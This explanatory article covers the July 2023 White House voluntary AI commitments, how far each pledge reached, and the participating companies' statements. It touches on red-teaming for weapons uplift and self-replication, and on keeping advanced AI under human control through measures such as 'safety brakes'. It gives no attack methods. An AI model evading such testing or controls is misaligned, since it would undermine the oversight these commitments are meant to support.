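# The White House Announcement of Voluntary AI Commitments, July 21, 2023

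## What happened at the White House on July 21, 2023?

On July 21, 2023, President Joe Biden announced that seven American companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on the safety, security and trustworthiness of their artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Biden spoke for about five minutes in the Roosevelt Room of the White House, with one executive from each company beside him, and left without taking questions.

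### Background

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes text on request, in November 2022. Rival products followed, including Google's Bard, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks* (2023). These are generative AI systems, which produce new text, images, sound or video. In *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers*, Reuters reporters Bose and Shepardson described companies rushing into the market, millions of people trying the tools, and growing worry about privacy, jobs, scams and misinformation.

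The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Agencies could apply older laws, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation of ChatGPT. The administration had published two voluntary guides, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework. Congress had many competing proposals but no agreement. According to The Washington Post's *Top Tech Firms Sign White House Pledge To Mitigate AI Risks* (2023), the administration was using voluntary pledges as a stopgap, as it had nearly two years earlier when it sought public cybersecurity commitments from big technology companies at a similar White House summit.

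Talks with AI companies were under way by April 2023, when Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from several firms, including OpenAI and Microsoft, to discuss cybersecurity risks. She urged them to consider ways of marking AI-generated content, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.

The pledges were set in motion on May 4, when Vice President Kamala Harris hosted four chief executives in the Roosevelt Room: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The Spokesman-Review called it the first White House gathering of major AI chief executives since the release of tools such as ChatGPT. Biden dropped by and told them, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger," as Boak (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Biden discusses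 risks, promises of artificial intelligence with tech leaders*. Afterwards, Harris (2023) wrote in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products, and that she looked forward to follow-up in the coming weeks.

The White House (2023) readout of that meeting lists three topics: openness about AI systems, ways of evaluating them, and protection against attackers. The July pledges covered all three. On a call with reporters the evening before the meeting, an official said that red-teaming had worked well in cybersecurity and that the government now wanted to adapt it to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT (White House, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements*, 2023). Red-teaming means evaluating a system by deliberately trying to make it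 fail or cause harm. Major AI companies had already agreed to let thousands of people try this on their models in August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas.

Meta was one of the seven companies, although it had not been at the May meeting eleven weeks earlier. The week before that meeting, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had mentioned AI more than 20 times while opening an earnings call. *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited to its A.I. summit* (Mollman, 2023) quoted an official's explanation that the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products.

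### How the pledges came about

NPR's Shivaram reported on the day of the announcement, in *Biden and tech leaders announce commitments to manage artificial intelligence*, that the companies had worked with the White House on the commitments for ten weeks, which puts the start about a week after the May meeting. CNN's Diamond (2023), in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, also described a back-and-forth that began in May. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff managing AI policy for the White House, told CNN that officials had pressed throughout for commitments "as robust as possible", and called the result a bridge to regulation.

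Some of the work was visible at the time. The White House held a further meeting on cybersecurity threats at the companies' request. A June 20 White House statement, quoted in MeriTalk's *Biden Preps to Develop Decisive Actions on AI*, said that officials were "working on securing commitments from leading AI companies" and that senior staff were meeting on AI two or three times a week. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Meta, Others to Unveil AI Safeguards Amid Biden Push* (2023) attributed the outcome to months of "behind-the-scenes lobbying" but did not say who had lobbied whom. Neither Bloomberg's report nor Diamond's says who drafted the text or what the companies turned down, so it is hard to judge how much the White House won in those ten weeks.

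Diamond reported that the White House sought the views of AI safety and ethics experts outside the industry. Biden met eight technology experts from universities and advocacy groups in San Francisco on June 20, and Harris met consumer, labor and civil rights leaders in July. It is unclear how much any of them influenced the wording of the commitments.

The administration also consulted 20 foreign governments, including those of Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. The White House fact sheet on the pledges, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces in full, lists all 20 but does not describe what any of them asked for.

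On Thursday, July 20, a White House official briefed reporters by telephone and named the seven companies. Officials on the call would not confirm whether others would soon join, but said they expected more firms to feel obliged to meet the same standards, according to NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). The Associated Press had published the news by 5:42 on Friday morning, more than seven hours before Biden spoke, according to the time stamp on its *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree...* (2023).

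### The eight pledges

*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a short White House document (hereafter the pledge text), contains the full wording of the pledges and groups them under three headings. In plain terms, the companies agreed to do the following.

Safety:

1. Red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders, for misuse, harm to society and threats to national security.
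2. Work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

Security:

3. Invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and from insiders.
4. Give outsiders a reason, such as a prize or bounty, to find and report weaknesses.

Trust:

5. Develop and use watermarking, provenance records or both, so that people can tell when sound or images come from AI.
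6. Publish what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.
7. Give priority to research on the risks AI poses to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop and deploy frontier AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Under the first pledge, red-teamers should examine whether a model makes it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, whether it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, what it can do when connected to other tools or physical machinery, and whether it can copy itself. They should also test for bias and discrimination. Most of the seven companies already ran such tests internally, Diamond reported; the new commitment was that all seven would let outside experts test their models before release.

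Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to train it. Watermarking embeds a signal in a picture or recording itself, while provenance is a record attached to the file that shows where it came from. A frontier model is at least as capable as the most capable model the industry has produced so far. The term matters beyond the eighth pledge because a scope clause in the pledge text limits the pledges about particular models to generative models more powerful than any released at the time.

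### The event

At 1:18 p.m. the pool, the small group of journalists who cover the president for the rest of the press, was waiting in the Roosevelt Room. One of them jokingly asked the executives whether they were real or AI, and Biden answered "I'm the AI" as he walked in.

The White House transcript runs from 1:18 to 1:24 p.m. *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023*, by the Guardian's David Smith (2023), records that Biden entered at 1:20 and spoke for five and a half minutes. Biden thanked the companies, went through the commitments, called them "real" and "concrete", and said that managing the risks of AI would also take new laws, regulations and oversight. He said Harris was absent because she was traveling to Florida. The vice president's travel reports at the American Presidency Project (2023) show that she was on her way to Jacksonville to speak about the state's new standards for teaching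 Black history.

As Biden finished, Kelly O'Donnell of NBC News called out a question about China's hacking of cabinet officials. Biden kept walking and left the room. The pool reports record no other question to him. The question was relevant to Microsoft, one of the companies present, which had spent the previous week countering a Chinese government-organized hack of American officials' email, according to a New York Times story that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*.

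The executives followed Biden out after he told the room that they were going down to a meeting and that he would catch up with them later. Macau Daily Times' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*, a reprint of an Associated Press report, says the executives met Biden and other officials behind closed doors. It quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection, who attended and said the president was "very firm and clear" that he wanted the companies to keep innovating while giving the risks a lot of attention. At 2:15 the press office announced that the president's public schedule was over for the day.

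### Who was in the room

The White House gave the press pool a list of the executives that afternoon. The list called Kent Walker president of Google and Nick Clegg president of Meta, but the official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists both men as presidents of global affairs. The table uses the official titles for July and shows them beside the May list.

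| Company | May 4 | July 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | nobody | Adam Selipsky, chief executive of Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing arm |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| Google | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | Kent Walker, president of global affairs |
| Inflection | nobody | Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive and cofounder |
| Meta | nobody | Nick Clegg, president of global affairs |
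| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, chairman and chief executive | Brad Smith, vice chair and president |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Greg Brockman, president and cofounder |

All four companies from the May meeting returned on July 21, among seven in total, but Amodei was the only executive on both lists. Biden said in his speech that he and Harris had met "these leaders" two months earlier and that "most of them are here again", which was true of the companies but not of the people. The lists also do not support Bloomberg Government's report that morning that "many of the executives" expected on Friday had been at the May meeting, a point its later story, *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023), repeated after the speech.

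In May every company had sent its chief executive. In July Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sent other senior people, and Google's delegate was its head of global affairs, who works on policy. That seems natural for an event about commitments to a government, but three of the four men Harris and Biden had addressed in May were not there to make the promise in person.

### Did anyone sign anything?

The pledge text refers to "several companies" but names none as a party, and it has no signature lines. The seven companies' names come from the fact sheet and Biden's event. Biden said the companies had "agreed" to the commitments, and the New York Times story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser said the companies "formally announced" them at the White House.

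Other accounts used the language of signing. FedScoop wrote that the companies had "signed onto" the commitments, and NPR wrote that seven had "signed on". Both phrases can mean agreeing to a plan without signing a document. The White House also used "signed onto" when it described Apple joining the commitments in its 2024 fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions...*. The Washington Post wrote that newer firms had "signed the pledge", which more directly suggests a signature, but its story doesn't describe a signing.

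The best evidence for a signing comes from Amazon, which wrote the following week that it had "signed voluntary commitments" at the White House. Amazon was one of the companies involved, and it gave a place and a time. But neither the transcript nor David Smith's pool reports mention a signing, though presidents usually like to have such moments photographed. The companies could have signed a separate paper in the closed meeting or beforehand, but more likely Amazon used "signed" as the newspapers did, to mean that it had joined.

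A signature would have tied each company to a particular wording, but it would not have added a penalty for breaking it. White House officials acknowledged to Diamond that no enforcement mechanism existed. The only term the pledge text sets is that the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues take effect. Because the document left out the companies' names, others could join without anyone having to amend it. By the end of 2023 the White House counted 15 companies, and Apple joined in July 2024.

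## Did the pledges say what the administration said they did?

The pledges covered the subjects the administration said they covered, but they committed the companies to less than Biden's speech suggested. The biggest difference was that the pledges on testing, security, labeling and public reporting applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, a limit that neither Biden nor the fact sheet mentioned.

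### How the administration described the pledges

According to the White House transcript, Biden said companies had "an obligation to make sure their technology is safe" before releasing it. He said social media had shown the harm that powerful technology can do without safeguards. Bruce Reed told Diamond that tech companies had been wrong to resist oversight and new laws ten years before, and that AI was progressing even faster.

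Officials also presented the pledges as a start. The preface to the White House pledge text calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Reed told Diamond that testing by outside experts would help prepare for government oversight, and Diamond added that a regulator or licensing body might eventually take over the tests.

Biden said the companies would "implement" the commitments immediately, but the preface says they are "making" them immediately. This is a weaker claim, because a company can make a promise today that requires no action until its next big model.

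Biden's word "concrete" fits some pledges better than others. Diamond noted at the time that several lacked specificity. When Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they found no clear criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had kept a pledge, so they broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions. It is much easier to check whether a company offers a bounty for reporting flaws than whether it "empowers" its trust and safety teams.

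Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies using what they had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. A low score may just mean that a company didn't publish what it had done, since only the sixth pledge required it to publish much.

The pledges may have been "real" in the sense that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce some of them. The Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has treated some broken public promises as such, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Enforcement would presumably work best for pledges clear enough that a violation could be identified.

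### The speech, the fact sheet and the pledge text

The pledge text opens with a preface in which the administration sets out what companies have a duty to do, followed by a numbered list of what the companies committed to. Several of the strongest phrases in Biden's speech match the preface but have no equivalent in the list, so the last column of this table covers only the list.

| Subject | Biden's speech | Fact sheet | Numbered pledges |
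|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Make sure technology is safe before release | Internal and external security testing before release | Internal and external red-teaming for major releases of models in scope |
| Test results | Make them public | Report capabilities, limitations and risks | Publish safety evaluations, except dangerous findings that it would be irresponsible to disclose |
| Labeling | Label altered or AI-generated content | Make sure users know when content is AI-generated | Mark AI-generated sound and images, with exceptions |
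| Model weights | Safeguard models against cyber threats | Protect unreleased weights; release weights only when intended and when security risks are considered | Protect unreleased weights of models in scope |
| Bias, privacy and children | Root out bias, strengthen privacy, shield children | Prioritize research on bias and privacy; roll out AI that mitigates the dangers | Prioritize research; commit "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children |
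| Education and jobs | Invest in education and new jobs | Nothing among the pledges | Support education and training |

The companies promised to test their models for dangers but did not promise that their products would be safe. The pledges set no passing standard and do not require a company to withhold a model that tests badly. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organization GovAI, that the pledges do not specify how red-teaming should affect the decision to release a model. For example, a company does not have to brief its senior staff on the results before release, and outside experts might see an early version of a model that changes before launch.

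The list doesn't explicitly require testing "before release", but it implies this by referring to tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". No test available in 2023 could have guaranteed safety. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that there was no straightforward way to find every dangerous capability of such systems. His comment appears in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an almost line-by-line commentary on the fact sheet.

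Biden described the pledge to publish results without mentioning that the text exempts results that would be irresponsible to disclose. The exception is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a weapon could be dangerous. But each company decides for itself what to withhold, and the public has no way to check those decisions.

Governments might have filled that gap, but the pledge on sharing information with them is weak. According to the fact sheet, the companies commit to sharing information, but the numbered pledge is only to "work toward" sharing it. The firmest part is a promise to set up or join a forum for safety standards. Ee and O'Brien noted that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement.

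The labeling pledge has the most exceptions. It leaves out text, which Withers called a missed opportunity because the most powerful systems of the day mainly produced text. It also leaves out any sound or images that people can easily distinguish from reality, and the default voices of AI assistants. It applies only to systems that a company introduces after developing its watermarking system, and it sets no date for finishing that work. Biden and the preface referred to AI-altered content, but the numbered pledge covers only AI-generated content, so it is unclear whether a real photograph edited with AI would count.

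Within those limits, the companies made fairly specific promises. The mark would identify the service or model but not the user, and each company would build a tool to check whether a piece of content came from its system. Withers cautioned that people could generally defeat watermarks by editing the content.

On model weights, the fact sheet went further than the pledge text. In the copy AGORA reproduces, the companies "agree that it is vital" to release weights only when they intend to and when they have considered the security risks. Under the numbered pledge, companies should prevent theft and leaks by limiting access to staff who need it, watching for insider threats and storing the weights securely. The pledge contains no such agreement about release.

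Paul Scharre of CNAS called the fact sheet's version "a gaping hole" because other people can strip the safeguards from a model once its weights are public. The pledge text is even looser, since a company could publish its weights without considering security at all. Scharre's colleague Tim Fist pointed out that companies already had a strong financial reason to guard weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce.

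Biden spoke of "rooting out bias and discrimination," but the seventh pledge promises only to prioritize research. The companies also made firmer commitments to test for bias and discuss it in their public reports. The pledges offer little on privacy and children beyond the seventh pledge's general aims, and the fact sheet's summary of the pledges omits children. Neither document's list of commitments includes the "new jobs" Biden mentioned in his speech.

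### Which models did the pledges cover?

The scope clause limits five of the eight pledges to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The five pledges cover red-teaming, the security of model weights, bounties for reporting flaws, watermarking and public reports. The limit does not apply to the pledges on sharing information, researching social risks and helping with problems such as cancer.

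Those five pledges therefore did not cover GPT-4 as OpenAI sold it in July 2023 or, as Fist noted, any rival that only equaled it. If a company had released a new model as capable as GPT-4 the following week, the pledges would not have required it to red-team the model or report on it. OpenAI and the others may well have tested their existing products anyway, but the announcement did not oblige them to. People listening to Biden would probably have assumed he meant the chatbots they were already using.

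Llama 2, which Meta released the same week as the announcement, was also outside the clause. It was already on the market and less capable than GPT-4, which Fist called the best general-purpose system of the day. Meta had also made the model's weights available for anyone to download, and the weights pledge protects only unreleased weights. Scharre wrote that an uncensored version of one Llama 2 variant appeared online within a day. Meta could even publish the weights of a future model far stronger than GPT-4 without breaking that pledge, although it would have to red-team the model first.

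Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it its most capable model yet and saying it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the clause "almost certainly" covered it. Google therefore owed the public a report on its safety tests, but it released the model without one. The company said it had tested the model before release and that documentation was coming. It did not answer when asked whether it had given the model to the British or American government testing institutes.

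According to Fortune, Google published a first document three weeks after the model became available as a "preview", and said any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". The pledge text sets no deadline for reports, which gave Google an argument. But Biden had said that making technology safe before release included publishing the results, and by that standard Google was late.

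It is less clear whether the five pledges cover other models. Suppose a company releases one that is stronger than GPT-4 but weaker than a rival's latest. If "current" means July 2023, the pledges cover it. If "current" means the day of release, they don't, and a company could avoid them for as long as it stayed in second place. The named examples favor the July 2023 reading, but the text is ambiguous. It also doesn't specify how to measure whether one model is "overall more powerful" than another, or who should decide.

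The administration changed the clause in September 2023, when Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined. The White House's document for this second group, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, applies the pledges to models more powerful than the best one the company itself has produced. This made sense for companies behind the frontier, which might otherwise have joined without ever building a model the pledges covered. If this version had applied to Meta, a successor stronger than Llama 2 would have been covered even if it was weaker than GPT-4.

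The September version was looser in other ways. Companies had to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the text allowed for privacy laws and contracts. The White House's September fact sheet called the eight companies' promises a "second round" of commitments. It did not apply the new scope to the original seven companies, so those seven seem to have remained under the July wording.

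### How long do the pledges last?

The pledges last until regulations cover "substantially the same issues", but the text doesn't specify whether those regulations must be American or federal, or whether rules on testing alone would end the testing pledge while the others continued. Officials probably had federal rules in mind, because the preface goes on to promise executive action and bipartisan legislation. *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, called the timing of those measures "an open question", and Congress was not close to passing a national AI law.

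On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order, a directive to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. He said the order would use the Defense Production Act, a law for urgent national needs, to make companies tell the government about their large AI systems and share the results of independent safety tests. He also said "we still need Congress to act", according to the White House transcript.

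The administration kept the pledges in place after the order and added Apple to them nine months later, when the White House called them "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois noted, but Wang and colleagues wrote that this did not undo the pledges. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026.

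Trump returned to a voluntary approach on June 2, 2026, with an order allowing the government to spend up to a month before release examining the most advanced models for national security risks. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he was concerned it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order encourages developers to provide early access but doesn't require it, and it disclaims any intention to create a licensing system.

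In August officials said the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The threshold for which models it covers is classified, whereas the 2023 scope clause was vague but public. Because the framework is voluntary, it is hard to count as the "regulations" that would end the pledges.

California has come closer with SB 53, which was signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026 and covers some of the same issues in much more detail. The law requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased weights (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a new frontier model, a deadline the 2023 pledges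 lacked. They may withhold sensitive details but must describe and justify what they leave out.

SB 53 also replaces "overall more powerful" with a threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. Its fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It replaces some of the pledges, but it does not require watermarks, bounties for finding flaws, or work on bias, privacy or child safety.

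New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. The laws may face federal opposition because an earlier Trump order on state AI regulations set up a litigation task force in the Justice Department, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Nobody seems to have argued outright that any of these laws has met the duration clause. The closest to such an argument was *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. It said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning companies' promises on safety testing and security, but did not mention the clause or suggest that the 2023 pledges had expired. It also quoted Reed, who had left government for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, calling the bill "a triumph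 for transparency and trust". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The companies haven't publicly invoked the clause either. When Anthropic removed the pledges from its website in March 2025, its cofounder Jack Clark said it still intended to honor them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). In July 2026, Anthropic still had separate published frameworks for its legal duties under SB 53 and for the safety measures it had adopted voluntarily.

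## What did the seven companies say that day?

Six of the seven companies made statements on July 21, and all six welcomed the pledges. Anthropic seems to have made no public statement until the following week. The companies mostly described work they were already doing. Only Microsoft added a long list of its own promises, and only Microsoft and Inflection asked for binding rules that day.

### Who spoke, and how

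Amazon, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI published posts on their websites, while Meta gave reporters a statement by Nick Clegg. By 11:30 a.m., nearly two hours before Biden walked in, FedScoop had updated its story with comments from Clegg, Google's Kent Walker and Microsoft's Brad Smith. FedScoop named Smith as the writer of Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*. Walker's comment repeated two sentences from the top of Google's *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*.

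Neither Amazon's post nor Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023) names an author. OpenAI reprinted the whole pledge under a short introduction. It quoted Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, rather than Greg Brockman, who was at the White House.

Dario Amodei was at the White House too, but that day's reports by FedScoop, Bloomberg Government and the Associated Press do not quote him or anyone else from Anthropic. He discussed the pledges in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a Senate hearing on July 25. Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) a day later. The table uses these two statements for Anthropic, so the company had several more days than the others to decide what to say.

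| Company | New promises | Binding law | Extreme risks | Said that pledges covered only future models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None | No position | Only in restating the pledges | Yes, in its own words |
| Anthropic (July 25 and 26) | A process for disclosing national security risks | Mandatory safety tests that models must pass | Biological attacks; a threat to humanity | No |
| Google | Watermarking "soon" | No position | None | No |
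| Inflection | A paper on safety | Comprehensive regulation; a ban on AI in electioneering | AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task | Partly |
| Meta | None | No position | None | No |
| Microsoft | A separate list of 14 commitments | Licensing and a new regulator | Dangerous capabilities; loss of human control | No |
| OpenAI | None | No position | Dangerous capabilities, without details | Yes, by reprinting the scope clause |

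### New promises and existing practice

Bloomberg Government wrote that the pledges formalized and expanded some measures that major AI firms were already taking. A White House official told reporters that the pledges would change the status quo in some cases, according to FedScoop.

Google mostly listed work already under way, including flood forecasting, breast cancer screening, its 2018 AI Principles and rewards for people who find bugs. Its main new promise was to add watermarking and metadata "soon" to its latest generative models. That could be broader than the labeling pledge, which covered only models more powerful than the leading ones at the time, but Google gave no date. Google also said it would take part in the red-teaming exercise at DEF CON in August.

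Amazon restated the eight pledges and then described its products. It said its CodeWhisperer was the only coding assistant with built-in security scanning, and that its Titan models filtered out hate speech and violence. It also pointed to a tool for measuring bias and to the "service cards" that explain what its AI services are for. Customers could already use or read about all of these, so the statement gave little indication of what Amazon would do differently because of the pledges.

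Inflection summarized three of the pledges. Under the heading "Challenge and red-team everything", it described tests that its safety team was already running with help from outside experts. It also promised a paper on the safety of its systems and said it would share important findings with companies and governments.

Clegg called the pledges an "important first step" and a model for other governments. He said technology companies should be transparent about how their systems work and collaborate with government, academia and civil society, but he did not say what Meta would change. Meta had released Llama 2's weights three days earlier, so openness was already a selling point for the company.

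Microsoft did much more. Its post endorsed all eight pledges and linked to a 13-page document dated July 19, in which Microsoft (2023) set out 14 commitments of its own. Some overlap with the White House's list, but several are more specific:

- Microsoft would mark images from Bing Image Creator and Microsoft Designer with a record of their origin, and expected to finish the engineering by the end of 2023.
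- It would write a safety plan before it began training any highly capable model.
- It would publish a report every year on how it managed AI.
- It would follow the government's AI Risk Management Framework and confirm this in contracts with customers.
- Any AI system it built on a highly capable model to control critical infrastructure would have "safety brakes", meaning that it could disengage or shut down if it behaved in unintended ways.

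Unlike the White House's version, the promise on images applies to products already on the market and has a target date. The promise about contracts may be easier to enforce than a public pledge, because a customer could presumably complain of a breach.

Microsoft made only limited promises about outside testing. Testers of "high-risk" applications had to be independent of the team building the product, but they could still work for Microsoft. The company promised outside testers for highly capable models it might train itself in the future. For the OpenAI models it was selling through its cloud service, it would refer customers to whatever test results OpenAI published.

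Three of the 14 commitments were promises to support government policies that Microsoft could lobby for but not enact: a licensing system, rules requiring AI companies to know their customers, and a national registry of high-risk AI systems. In a later document, Microsoft marked its own additions in blue to distinguish them from the White House pledges.

### Support for binding law

Microsoft's licensing proposal was the most detailed call for regulation from the seven companies that day. Its post mentioned the registry, but the case for licensing was in the linked document. A new regulator would license the developers of a small number of very advanced models. Those developers would have to give notice of large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities, and have internal and external experts test the model at several stages before release.

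Data centers that train or run such models would need licenses too. Their operators would have to meet digital and physical security standards and, for sensitive uses, identify their customers, as banks do. They might also have to report very large uses of computing power. Microsoft argued that domestic rules would not be enough, because anyone with access to a model's weights could easily move them to another country.

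Licensing would have constrained Microsoft, which runs data centers of this kind, but it might also have protected the company from competition. The Associated Press reported that some experts and smaller rivals feared such regulation would favor rich early movers such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because newcomers could not afford to comply. Microsoft said it wanted regulation only for models that were very advanced or redefined the frontier, not for those that already existed. That would probably have exempted most small companies, at least until they tried to catch up with the leaders.

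Microsoft kept to this position. Its *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* supports a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included licensing by an independent oversight body.

The registry would be a federal website where the public could look up a high-risk system and see how an organization was using it and what that organization had done to keep it safe and protect people's rights. Microsoft modeled it on Amsterdam's online register of the algorithms the city uses. Microsoft also suggested that an executive order could require companies selling AI to federal agencies for critical decisions to certify that they met a minimum standard.

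Inflection said it hoped the pledges would eventually lead to comprehensive regulation, but did not describe what that should contain. It was more specific about elections, which none of the eight pledges mentions. With a presidential election due in 2024, it wanted lawmakers to "ban the use of AIs and chatbots around the ballot box." The post does not explain whether this would cover uses such as a campaign drafting a leaflet with a chatbot.

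OpenAI was more cautious. Makanju said that policymakers around the world were considering new laws and that the pledges contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the discussion. She did not say which laws OpenAI wanted. Google said it supported the efforts of national governments, the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Google, Amazon and Meta did not ask for legislation.

Four days later, Amodei told senators that legislation could go further than the pledges by requiring all models to pass safety tests before release. He accepted that strict rules might slow AI development substantially, and said this "may be a necessary outcome". No other company's statement conceded that safety might slow development that much.

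Amodei slightly overstated what the pledges covered. He recommended testing at regular points during training and said the pledges already committed Anthropic and others to "this type of testing". The pledge text refers to red-teaming for major public releases and does not mention tests during training.

### Extreme risks

Inflection gave the starkest warning on July 21. It wrote that within a decade, without real guardrails and new technical advances, an AI might "quickly get better than us at every conceivable cognitive task". It said the challenge was to keep such systems under human control. It complained that AI safety had been stuck in meetings, academic journals and "breathless op-eds", and called the day's announcement "a small but positive first step".

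Microsoft's linked document treated loss of control as an engineering problem to be solved with safety brakes and a second layer of protection at the data center. OpenAI mentioned its mission to build "safe and beneficial AGI", or artificial general intelligence, and its research on detecting dangerous capabilities. Examples of such capabilities, including weapons development and models that copy themselves, appeared in the reprinted pledges. Amazon repeated the first pledge's phrase about biological and cyber risks, but its own examples concerned bias, hate speech and insecure code. Google named misinformation and unfair bias as the problems AI might amplify.

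Anthropic offered the most evidence. Over six months, it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. Amodei testified that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that future systems would fill in all the difficult steps unless developers added safeguards. Anthropic also reported that automatic filters and changes to training had reduced harmful answers, and that it was already using both in its public model.

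Amodei also raised the possibility that highly autonomous AI could threaten humanity, but thought policymakers should approach that danger by working on nearer risks first. He gave three reasons for building AI despite these risks: the benefits could be profound, adversaries of the United States would have the technology if it gave it up, and the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI. The second reason assumes that a rival would develop the technology anyway, which is hard to test.

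Anthropic's concern about biology fits its account of how the pledges came about. The company said it was "pleased to advocate for and join in" the commitments, and Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* later specified that it had supported including red-teaming. This is one of the few clues to what any one company wanted from the talks with the White House.

### Which companies mentioned the limit to future models?

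Amazon was the only company to explain in its own words that the pledges concerned future models "overall more powerful than any currently released". Its explanation made the pledges sound narrower than they were, because that limit applies to only five of the eight. OpenAI reproduced the scope clause in full without comment.

Inflection said the companies were taking a precautionary approach to "the very largest AI models". The phrase suggests a limit, but a reader could easily have taken it to include the largest models of the time. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not mention the limit, and Google's examples were nearly all products already in use. Anthropic did not mention it either the following week, when it quoted the fact sheet's broad promise of security testing and described tests of a model it had already built. The pledge did not require those tests.

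### The Frontier Model Forum

On July 26, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for research and common standards on the safety of the most advanced models. The second pledge had called for a body of this kind. In their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023), the four companies promised a public library of tests, secure ways for companies and governments to share information about risks, and an advisory board.

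The founders had planned something like it before the event. In Microsoft's July 19 document, the same four companies (Google is listed as its parent, Alphabet) jointly promised to work with the White House to find or create a forum for safety standards. Outsiders would be able to check whether a company met those standards, and the four would report their progress to the White House at the end of 2023. The July 26 announcement lists independent evaluations among its aims but does not mention the year-end report or the White House pledges.

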